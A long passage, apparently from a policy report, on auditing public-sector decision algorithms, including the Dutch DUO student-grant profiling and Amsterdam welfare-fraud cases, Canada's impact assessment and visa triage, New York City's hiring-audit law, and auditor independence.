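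The test was also easy, because the program grouped students by the same three characteristics that the rule used to score them. An auditor could have found the high-risk combinations by reading the scoring table. The method would be more valuable for a complex model or for officials' choices, where no such table exists. It cannot find groups below the minimum size, and its results depend on the settings. In an earlier run on the same students, the students in the most heavily flagged group were all on intermediate vocational courses. The analysis also left out the 34,050 students whose distance was unknown, many of whom were migrants. Several of the researchers worked for Algorithm Audit, which offers the tool, so an independent test on another system would be useful.

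An auditor can apply the same stage-by-stage approach to other kinds of systems. *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a replica of the model that Centennial College in Canada uses to identify students at risk. The researchers measured disparities by gender, age and residency separately in the training data, the predictions and the later processing of the scores.

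### When is a disparity justified?

A ratio of 2.0 or 6.2 measures a disparity, but a court also has to decide whether the disparity is justified. Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In a 2012 case about Spanish pensions, the Court of Justice found that a rule about part-time work was indirect discrimination because more than 80 per cent of part-time workers were women.

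The Netherlands' highest social security court allows risk profiling if the distinctions it makes are suitable, necessary and proportionate. Preventing grant misuse is a legitimate aim. To show its criteria were suitable, DUO would need evidence that they predicted misuse, which it had for some distances but not for age or education. To show they were necessary, it would need to explain why a less discriminatory method, such as a score based on distance alone, would not work well enough. Proportionality requires weighing the money saved against the burden on students whom inspectors visited for no good reason.

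DUO had no internal standard for any of this. In 2019, after the childcare benefits scandal, it checked whether its rule used a protected characteristic directly, found that it did not, and apparently never considered indirect discrimination. The criteria had been public since 2012, yet the auditors found no sign that parliament, lawyers or journalists had warned the agency about them. According to Computable, the Dutch data protection authority later concluded that the criteria had no objective justification and that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory and therefore unlawful. The government apologised and set aside €61 million for refunds. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) goes further, calling the profiling discrimination based on both race and socio-economic status.

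A larger random sample might have shown that misuse was more common among students with a non-European background. This would have strengthened DUO's case, but might not have justified how it selected students for checks. If misuse had been twice as common, the agency would still have had to explain why it selected these students six times as often. It would also have had to defend sending inspectors to honest students because of how others with similar characteristics had behaved.

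### Ways to reduce a disparity

The simplest correction is to drop an input that has little value as evidence. DUO could have removed the education factor, which raised the scores of many students with a non-European background although there was no reliable evidence that it predicted misuse. The evidence for using age was just as weak, but removing it would probably have increased the disparity, because age was the only criterion that lowered these students' scores. An agency therefore has to measure the results by group again after each change.

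Raising the threshold for high risk can widen the gap between groups even though fewer people are flagged. If DUO had raised its threshold from 60 to 80 points in 2014, it would have flagged fewer than half as many students. But students with a non-European background would have been 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as all other students, instead of 2.0 times, because they made up a larger share of the highest scores. An agency can calculate these figures for several thresholds before it chooses one. It could also make the rates equal by setting a different threshold for each ethnic group, but it would have to know everyone's ethnicity and openly treat people differently because of it, which would be hard to defend in court.

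Agencies can also correct the human part of the process. Algorithm Audit recommended that DUO stop using the same criterion in both the score and the manual selection. It also suggested showing officials only the relevant characteristics, not the student's name.

Apart from chance differences, random selection removes the disparity in who gets checked, but it finds far less misuse. At DUO's rates, inspectors would need about eleven times as many visits to find the same number of cases. A compromise is to select most cases by risk and a fixed share at random. Checking the random share finds some misuse that the risk score misses, and over several years it provides the comparison group that DUO lacked.

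### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Developers of a statistical model can also change how much each past case counts in training. Amsterdam tried this with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of them gender or ethnic background. The city had trained it on past investigations, which could reflect earlier caseworkers' prejudices.

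The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants, and had experts investigate those it flagged. Lighthouse, a non-profit newsroom, calculated four measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
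| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on three of the measures, but a flag against them was more likely to be right. The city chose to equalise the third measure, the likelihood of being wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

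To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose that, in the records, investigators found 240 of 600 Western applicants and 260 of 400 non-Western applicants worth investigating. A developer can count each of the 240 cases 1.25 times and each of the 260 cases 0.77 times, and adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction, so that the rate is 50 per cent in both groups. The model is then less likely to treat nationality, or anything that correlates with it, as a reason to investigate. This method makes sense if the original difference came from biased investigators, but if the difference was real, reweighting removes accurate information from the training data.

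On the test data, reweighting removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. When groups really differ, it is mathematically impossible to make all the measures equal, but a more accurate model can still improve several at once. Lighthouse therefore overstates the limit when it says that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another.

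From June to August 2023 Amsterdam used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had listed more equal treatment among the model's advantages in its public register of algorithms. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The live applicants may have differed from those in the training data, and chance may have played a part over such a short period.

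The model did not save work either. The city had wanted fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but the number of investigations rose and the success rate hardly changed. One cause was probably that the threshold for flagging cases was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients, so the model greatly overestimated how common problems were. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the threshold does not explain the reversed bias.

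Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives three reasons for the city's decision to stop: the bias, the lack of improvement over caseworkers, and growing political pressure. A council of welfare recipients had also sharply criticised the project. The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, while Lighthouse's later account dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

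The tests were unusually open, even though privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data. Lighthouse sent its code to officials, who ran it and returned the totals. Other agencies could let outside auditors work this way. But Lighthouse had to trust the city to report the results honestly, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

Other Dutch authorities have withdrawn such systems. Rotterdam ranked its benefit recipients with a model that used 315 inputs and put it on hold in 2021, Lighthouse Reports found. A state commission on discrimination and racism has since advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services (Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*). But withdrawing a model does not remove bias from human decisions. Before the Amsterdam pilot, caseworkers wrongly investigated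 women more often than men, and at DUO in 2014, the officials' selection added more to the disparity than the score did. An agency that goes back to manual selection also needs to compare how often its staff select people from each group.

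## What should an auditing standard require?

When DUO checked its own scoring rule for bias in 2019, it looked only for direct use of a protected characteristic. The agency had itself decided what to test, what evidence to use and what counted as a pass. An auditing standard sets all three in advance, so that an agency cannot pass by choosing an easy test.

### Standards for organisations, certifiers and systems

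To find out whether an automated system works, an auditor needs a standard for the system itself. The best-known international standard in this field, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), instead sets requirements for how an organisation manages its systems, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, keeping records and correcting problems. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against it, including the competence of their auditors. A city could hold a valid certificate from a competent firm while its heating assistance program wrongly counted disability pensions as income, because the certifier checks that the city has a process for finding such errors but does not re-decide any claims.

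The European Union has commissioned standards that cover both organisations and systems. The AI Act states general requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the technical detail to two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline. In October 2025 they released a first draft, on quality management, for comment and set a new target of late 2026 for the main standards. The delay helped persuade legislators to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Council of the EU adopted the postponement on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Even when the standards are ready, the developers of most high-risk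 systems, including those for public benefits, will be able to assess their own compliance.

### The parts of a standard

A standard for auditing a system has to settle eight matters. For each one, the table contrasts a vague requirement with a checkable one, using the heating allowance as an example. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The audit covers the algorithm | The audit covers the current version of the program, its income data, the instructions to staff, the refusal letters and the handling of appeals |
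| Criteria | The system is fair and lawful | Every rule in the code matches a cited section of the statute |
| Evidence and access | The city provides relevant documents | The auditor can run invented cases on the live version and take files directly from the decision log |
| Sampling | The auditor examines a representative sample | The auditor draws 400 of the past year's decisions at random, adds 100 from each group with a special rule, and lists every case left out |
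| Material fault | The auditor reports significant errors | A fault is material if the code contradicts the law or if more than 3 per cent of decisions are wrong |
| Opinion | The auditor summarises the findings | The auditor marks each criterion as met, not met or impossible to test |
| Publication | The city is open about the results | The city publishes the report and its reply before launch |
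| New audit | The city repeats the audit regularly | The city orders a new audit after any change to the law, the data source or the group of claimants, and at least every two years |

An auditor could declare vague requirements met without opening a file, and a second auditor could reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

### Boundary and criteria

An auditor who examined only DUO's scoring rule would have missed much of the disparity, which grew when officials chose whom to visit. An audit must therefore cover what staff do with an algorithm's output. It should also cover what happens when people object, because people need to know where to ask questions and lodge objections, according to *Understanding algorithms* (2021) by the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office.

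Some rules exempt whole kinds of software. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, does not apply to programs that carry out straightforward criteria set by law, such as a minimum age of 18, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The reasoning is that such programs do not replace anyone's judgement. But a programmer still has to translate the law into code, and many of Colorado's nine hundred incorrect rules came from mistakes in that translation. The faulty heating program could well fall outside the Directive too.

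The Dutch Court of Audit wrote its criteria for simple rules as well as machine learning. Its *Audit framework for algorithms* (2021) is a spreadsheet of risks and controls in four areas:

- governance: who is responsible for the algorithm, and what the agency has agreed with its suppliers
- privacy: whether the agency may use the personal data and has told people about it
- model and data: whether the data are good enough, and whether anyone has tested the output for errors and bias
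- IT controls: who can open or change the system, and whether it logs what they do

Ethical questions, such as whether people can check the algorithm's decisions, run through all four.

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports the results of the Court applying the framework to nine algorithms at nine government organisations. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not. One of the six assessed the quality of passport photographs. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced its development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what, and could not verify for itself that the algorithm judged photographs correctly. If the algorithm had rejected good photographs of people with darker skin more often than other people's, for example, the office might never have known.

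The police failed because they did not check for bias in the Criminality Anticipation System, a program they used to forecast where and when incidents were likely. If such a program learns from police records, it can have the same problem as DUO's data, because officers record more incidents in neighbourhoods they patrol more often.

Security was the most widespread weakness. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The agencies that award housing benefits and state pensions were among those with inadequate IT controls.

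These results do not mean that six of the nine algorithms made wrong decisions. The Court rates controls on the basis of documents and interviews, according to *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by two of its staff, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen. An algorithm that makes the right decisions can fail because too many people have the password, and a well-managed one can pass with a wrong rule in its code if nobody tests that rule. The Court also chose the nine partly for their risk, so the two-thirds failure rate is not an estimate for Dutch government algorithms in general.

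The audits seem to have changed behaviour. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen write that organisations greatly improved their privacy records afterwards, although this is the auditors' own account of their influence. One organisation had more than fifty privacy assessments to finish and only a small team to do them. The auditors also found no standard method for dealing with bias, which makes that part of the framework harder to apply consistently.

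In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems in past or current use. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems. Only 5 per cent, or about 22 systems, were in the public register of algorithms. Many of the 433 were experiments, but 120 were in regular use, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), so the register covered at most about 18 per cent of those. The Court also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low risk to avoid the AI Act's stricter rules. An auditing standard that applied only to systems their owners considered risky would therefore miss those whose risks the owners had underestimated.

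The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) has included AI in its annual audits since 2022. It chose algorithms at Customs and the police for its 2025 audit, according to a letter from the Court.

### Evidence and sampling

Auditors need access to a system to test it, because documents show only what the agency or its supplier wrote down. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department that uses proprietary software to obtain and keep every released version. The government must also retain the right to test the software for an audit or court case and to let outside parties examine it. An auditor can check compliance by asking for the version that ran on a particular day. A similar clause in the contract for the Dutch passport-photo algorithm would have given the identity office a way to test it.

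An auditor with full access still has to decide what to measure, and accuracy, the share of outputs that are right, can leave out a lot. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics under eight reasonable set-ups, for instance with and without worked examples in its instructions. Accuracy, measured against topics assigned by human coders, ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet 24.3 per cent of the questions received different topics under different set-ups. For 215 questions, the answer matched the human coding under some set-ups and not under others. If a benefits agency used a model in this way, some people's results would depend on a technical choice that had almost no effect on overall accuracy.

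Yorke ran one set-up five times unchanged, and the topic assigned to 65 questions (5.4 per cent) changed at least once. Agreement between set-ups did not show that an answer was right. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed on a topic that differed from the human one.

The choice of cases greatly affected the reported accuracy. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although no answers had changed. A supplier could raise its reported accuracy in the same way by removing "unclear" claims from a test, so the sampling rule in the table requires the auditor to list every excluded case.

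Agencies often plan to have an official review uncertain outputs, so Yorke also tested a rule that flagged any output with a confidence score below 0.99. Across the eight set-ups, the share of outputs flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent. The rule flagged the fewest in a set-up where the model reasoned before answering, and only 68.7 per cent of the unflagged outputs there were correct. An agency using this rule with that set-up could truthfully state that people review all uncertain outputs, even though they would see fewer than one in a hundred of all outputs.

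The percentages would not apply to a benefits system. GPT-4o is an old model, and some of the questions have no single right topic. Human coders filed one, a request for help for a women's refuge in financial crisis, under crime, while three of the set-ups filed it under social welfare. In the set-up with reasoning, the score may not have measured confidence in the final answer. These limits are reasons to measure each system's stability, because nobody can predict it from the accuracy figure. For a system that uses a language model, a standard should require the auditor to repeat identical cases, vary the set-up, and report how many outputs reach an official and how accurate the rest are. For a program that applies coded rules, the auditor can spend that effort checking the rules against the law.

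### Material faults and the opinion

Financial auditors call an error material if it is large enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts. A faulty decision system can cause material harm by charging 50,000 people slightly too much or by leaving five people without any income. The drafters of a standard have to choose between setting a numerical threshold for material harm and leaving it to the auditor's judgement.

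A fixed pass mark makes audits comparable and stops an agency from deciding what is good enough after it has seen the results. But one pass mark cannot suit every use. Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance, and one British framework gives an illustrative threshold of more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable to reviewers. That might be enough for summaries of letters that an official will read anyway, but if the outputs are refusals of a heating allowance, it could leave nearly one in five of the refused households with an unacceptable decision.

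A system that should fail an audit can also meet a numerical threshold. Suppose a standard allowed students with a non-European background to be classed as high risk at most 1.25 times as often as students of Dutch origin. DUO's rule would have failed in 2014, when the ratio was 2.0, but passed in 2019, when missing addresses lowered it to 0.9. Agencies also change their behavior to meet thresholds, as American states did when they "mitigated" food-benefit errors instead of reporting them.

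The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to define suitable measures and thresholds before they test, but it does not set the numbers. Developers therefore cannot change the thresholds after seeing the results, but they can still choose lenient ones. An auditing standard should instead set a default limit for each type of decision, stricter where an error does more harm, and make an agency publish its reasons for any departure before the audit begins. Some faults, such as code that contradicts the statute, need no numerical limit because they are material however few people they have affected so far. The auditor must use judgement to decide whether a disparity is justified, so the standard should require written reasons for that decision.

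A numerical limit also has to allow for chance. If an auditor finds 8 errors in a random sample of 400, the estimated error rate is 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 per cent. If the limit is 3 per cent, the system passes when judged by the estimate but fails when judged by the upper end of the interval. The upper end is the better test because it gives the agency a reason to pay for a larger sample. With the same error rate in a sample of 1,000, the upper end would be 2.9 per cent and the system would pass.

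The Dutch Court of Audit reaches its opinion in four steps that separate measurement from judgement. The auditors first rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rate the remaining risk. If a control is ineffective, the risk starts as high, but the auditors can lower it because of the context or other safeguards. Next they conclude whether the algorithm complies with the framework. If it does not, they decide how serious a finding to record against the minister. If the auditors publish each step, readers can see that a control failed and why the auditors still thought the risk acceptable. A standard should add a rating for criteria that the auditor could not test. The passport-photo algorithm did not deserve a clean opinion because nobody could verify that it worked, even though it may have worked perfectly.

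### Canada's impact score

Before anyone audits a system, Canada's Directive requires the department to complete a questionnaire that determines how much scrutiny the system needs. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The total places the system at one of four levels, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

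| Level | Share of maximum score | Peer review | Human involvement | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

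People have the right to challenge a decision whatever the system's impact score, and the department must always tell them how. This is sensible because the score is a forecast, and someone wrongly refused by a "low-impact" system needs a remedy as much as anyone else.

The questionnaire makes departments consider risks early and publish their answers, but its scoring has two weaknesses. First, if safeguards earn at least 80 per cent of their points, the department deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. A system with 90 risk points has 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts it at level III. If it also has 62 safeguard points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent. That puts it at level II, where the Directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision. One fewer safeguard point would have kept it at level III. Second, a department that does not know the answer to a question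 must choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, this counts an unknown risk as the lowest risk. A standard should instead give an unknown risk the highest score until someone has investigated it.

The peer reviewer first checks the questionnaire and confirms the level, which limits such mistakes. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also asks reviewers to assess data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the model. They should have access to the model "where possible" but don't have to reproduce its results. Their report must give the model version and separate major issues from minor ones. A major issue often requires substantial changes before launch, but the guide leaves the decision to the senior official responsible for the program, who must consider the report and the department's reply.

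Canada's rules on publishing peer reviews show how a vague requirement can be made checkable. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the original Directive required peer review without saying when it had to happen or whether it had to be made public. Since 2023, departments have had to publish the full review or a plain-language summary before launching a system. They are still only encouraged to publish their response, so readers may learn what the reviewer recommended but not whether the department did it.

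### What the visa triage review left out

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, began using models in 2018 to sort visitor visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated both models and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. The models sort applications by complexity and approve the eligibility of routine ones. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. When it announced the expansion, IRCC (2022) emphasised that the system never refuses applications or recommends refusing them.

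*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the system's impact assessment and the accompanying peer review by Canada's National Research Council. The assessment placed the system at level II and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none. It recorded audit trails, logs of overrides, bias tests and an analysis by gender, though many of the underlying documents are not public. It also stated that officers do not see the system's rules or analysis, which should protect them from automation bias. But it gave little detail about what information the models use or how they define a complex case, and it did not substantially address differences by nationality or wealth.

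The system could lead to unequal results even though it only approves applications, which is the department's main argument for a low rating. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries and all of them are eligible. The model approves 600 from the first country and 200 from the second, and officers wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the rest from each. The first country then has 40 refusals and the second has 80, although the software refused nobody and the officers treated everyone alike. An auditor could check for this by comparing refusals and waiting times by nationality among applicants whom officers later confirmed to be eligible.

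Das and colleagues also read online discussions among applicants, who worried about nationality and about delays that could keep parents away from a birth or make someone lose a job. Only about 5 per cent of the 3,227 posts in the collection concerned visitor visas, and they are not evidence that the models caused any delay. They do show that time matters to the people affected, which the assessment barely considered.

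The peer review focused on the modelling method. The reviewers described how IRCC had trained and tested its decision trees, which sort cases through yes-or-no questions, and praised them as simple and clear. They suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the trees because they are easier to explain. The reviewers did not evaluate how officers decide the applications that the models pass to them.

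The peer review was also out of date. The National Research Council wrote it in 2018, so it cannot have covered the 2022 versions or the model for the rest of the world. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not address everything in the Directive, which took effect only in 2019. Readers who saw a new assessment published with a peer review could easily assume that both described the same system.

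Canada's scope guide now lists changes that require a new impact assessment, including better analytical capabilities, a different group of clients and use for another service. Extending the visa models to every country would clearly count. Retraining counts only if it significantly affects how the model works. That rule is reasonable for a single update, but the peer reviewers endorsed retraining every three months, which would produce 16 versions in four years. Small changes between versions could add up until the model differed greatly from the one the reviewers had seen.

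To make the trigger for a new audit checkable, a standard could require the agency to compare each new version of the software with the last one audited. The agency could run the same 1,000 test cases through both and order a new audit if more than, say, 20 results changed. The standard would need a separate trigger for changes in the law, which can make unchanged software wrong.

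## Who should set the standards, and who should audit?

Even a precise standard achieves little if the auditor can't access the system or has a reason to be lenient with its owner. Governments use five kinds of auditor. The table compares their usual strengths and weaknesses, which vary with the law governing each one.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Skill | Cost | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
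| Agency's own audit unit | Weak | Immediate | Knows the program and its law | Low | Only what the agency's head allows |
| National audit office | Strong | Broad powers to demand records | Strong on controls, less so on models | High per audit | Reports to parliament but gives no orders |
| Regulator or ombudsman | Strong | Broad within its remit | Strong on law and complaints | Moderate | A regulator may give orders, an ombudsman recommends |
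| Dedicated public body | Strong if its funding is secure | Depends on its statute | Can recruit specialists | High at first | Depends on its statute |
| Accredited private auditor | Weak if the agency chooses and pays | Depends on the contract | Varies by firm | Moderate to high | None of its own |

American states use their own quality-control teams to recheck food-benefit payments. Carney says in-house checks like these can detect the greatest volume and range of problems, but he thinks it takes "heroic optimism" to expect agencies to correct themselves. Consultants helped states "mitigate" their errors instead of reporting them, which supports his view.

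National audit offices, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit, choose what to examine and answer to parliament rather than ministers. An ombudsman is also independent but usually starts from complaints, as Australia's did with the aged-care tool. In that case, the department only "noted" the main recommendation. Data protection regulators in Europe can order an agency to stop using personal data unlawfully, but they do not specialize in checking whether a program calculates a benefit correctly.

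In 2023, Spain created AESIA, an agency dedicated to supervising AI. The EU's AI Act lets such authorities demand technical documents, and in some cases source code, and order changes to a system that breaks its rules. For benefits systems, these powers will matter little until the Act's high-risk duties apply in December 2027, and they will not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

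Accredited private auditors, such as the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, have their competence checked by national accreditation bodies. Their main advantage is that they can hire more staff as demand grows, whereas public auditors have limited capacity. The Dutch survey counted 120 AI systems in regular use, not including simpler programs. If a team of four takes three months to audit one system, auditing all 120 every two years would take 60 auditors. A public auditor will probably have to concentrate on the riskiest systems and rely on others for routine checks.

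### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has run the best-documented trial of mandatory private audits. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers certain software that private employers and city agencies use to hire or promote people. *Null Compliance* (2024), the first study of how employers responded, describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

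An independent auditor must examine the tool in the year before an employer uses it. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The auditor mainly calculates ratios of selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit does not cover age or disability. The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool works, and a tool that is equally wrong about everyone could have perfect ratios. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an interview app that gave a reporter 6 out of 9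 for English after she answered only in German.

Employers decide for themselves whether a tool falls under New York City's AI audit law. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", a phrase quoted in Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*. The city's rules narrowed this to tools whose output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion that people reached by other means. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several and conclude, without telling anyone, that it needs no audit.

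Few employers published audits or notices. About two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black found audits from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit. That is not the compliance rate, because some of the other 373 may have used no such software and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. An outsider cannot tell these employers from those that broke the law, which is the problem the title refers to.

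The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a report published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls did not reach the right department, Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). No court has tested these potential violations, but the gap is too large for differences in interpretation alone to explain.

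The city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The department has since gained more money and staff, and a commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement across the department's work. It is not yet clear whether this will extend to hiring software.

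### What carries over to public agencies

The most important lesson is that the owner of a system should not make the final decision on whether it needs an audit. A benefits office could make the same argument as the New York employers, that its officials treat a risk score as one factor among several. Agencies should list every system that affects decisions about people, including those they consider exempt, and give a reason for each exemption. An auditor could then check a sample of the reasons, and a missing entry would itself be a violation.

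Such a list also needs outside checks. The Comptroller found in 2026 that New York City's inventory of its own AI tools was incomplete and relied on agencies to report what they used, according to City & State (2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that number does not show how many are missing. An auditor could look for omissions by comparing the list with purchase records.

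Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing audit requirements, just as they are for finding errors. A job applicant rarely knows that software rejected her, let alone that the employer should have published an audit of it. Benefit claimants are in the same position. The enforcing department therefore has to look for violations itself, and needs staff who can recognise them.

Other features of the New York trial do not apply to governments. Fines are a weak deterrent for an agency because taxpayers pay them and the officials responsible may not notice. It would work better to set a deadline after which the agency may not use an unaudited system. Agencies are also easier to audit than employers in one respect, because they usually hold records of everyone they refused, whereas a software supplier may have to pool data from several customers to get a large enough sample.

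### When the audited body chooses and pays

New York's rules bar auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. But the employer or supplier still picks and pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to describe a serious fault as minor. The client can also ask several firms how they would approach the job and choose the most lenient, or write a contract that leaves out the part of the system most likely to fail. Even an honest auditor who carefully does everything in the contract can then miss the fault.

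Accreditation addresses auditors' skill more than their incentives. New York has no accreditation scheme for these auditors, so an employer has little assurance that a firm is competent. An accreditation body could require training, test auditors on systems with known faults, and forbid firms to sell advice to agencies they audit. But accredited firms would still have the same incentive as other firms to win repeat business.

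If a regulator assigns the auditors, their incentive to be lenient largely disappears. Agencies could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and the regulator could pick a firm at random from those with the right expertise. An agency could then no longer reward a lenient auditor, but it also couldn't drop an incompetent one, so the regulator would have to monitor quality.

Liability makes a careless auditor pay for the consequences. An agency that relied on a negligent report could sue to recover the cost of correcting its decisions. People whom the system wrongly refused would find it harder to win compensation, because they would need to prove that a proper audit would have prevented their loss. Fear of lawsuits may lead auditors to qualify their reports so heavily that nobody can use them.

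In a re-audit, a public body repeats a random sample of private audits and compares the findings. If it repeats 10 per cent, a firm that does 20 careless audits has an 88 per cent chance of having at least one of them repeated (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if a careless audit saves a firm 30,000, a 10 per cent chance of detection deters it only if being caught costs more than 300,000, for example through the loss of its accreditation.

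The best evidence on these remedies comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reported that auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and that the plants polluted less. The experiment cannot show which change mattered most. A chimney reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a disparity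 is justified, so re-audits of decision systems would work best for things that can be checked, such as an error rate or a rule that contradicts the statute.

### What suppliers tell public buyers

Agencies buy much of their software, and often their only account of how it works comes from the seller. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined how much sellers disclose in the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for suppliers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly American state and local governments, wrote the form for its members to use. Two researchers scored 39 completed forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), and the research team interviewed 19 people who sold or bought AI systems.

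Suppliers were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. But 22 got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. One supplier reported 90 per cent accuracy in "internal testing" without describing the test. None of the suppliers that gave figures had used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not repeat the tests or compare two products.

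The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so suppliers saw them as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Suppliers also worried about giving information to competitors. The coalition mainly checked whether a form was complete, not whether the answers were true. Some buyers had little interest in technical detail, and others lacked the expertise to interpret it.

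The 39 forms came from suppliers that had chosen to take part, so suppliers in general may disclose even less. The scores measure disclosure, so a good product can still score poorly. Kuehnert and colleagues, who worked with the coalition during the study, still see some use for the forms as a way to start a conversation. If a supplier writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask who reviews the outputs and how many errors they catch. But a form cannot replace an audit, which needs evidence beyond the supplier's own account of a product it is trying to sell.

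### Australia's proposed oversight body

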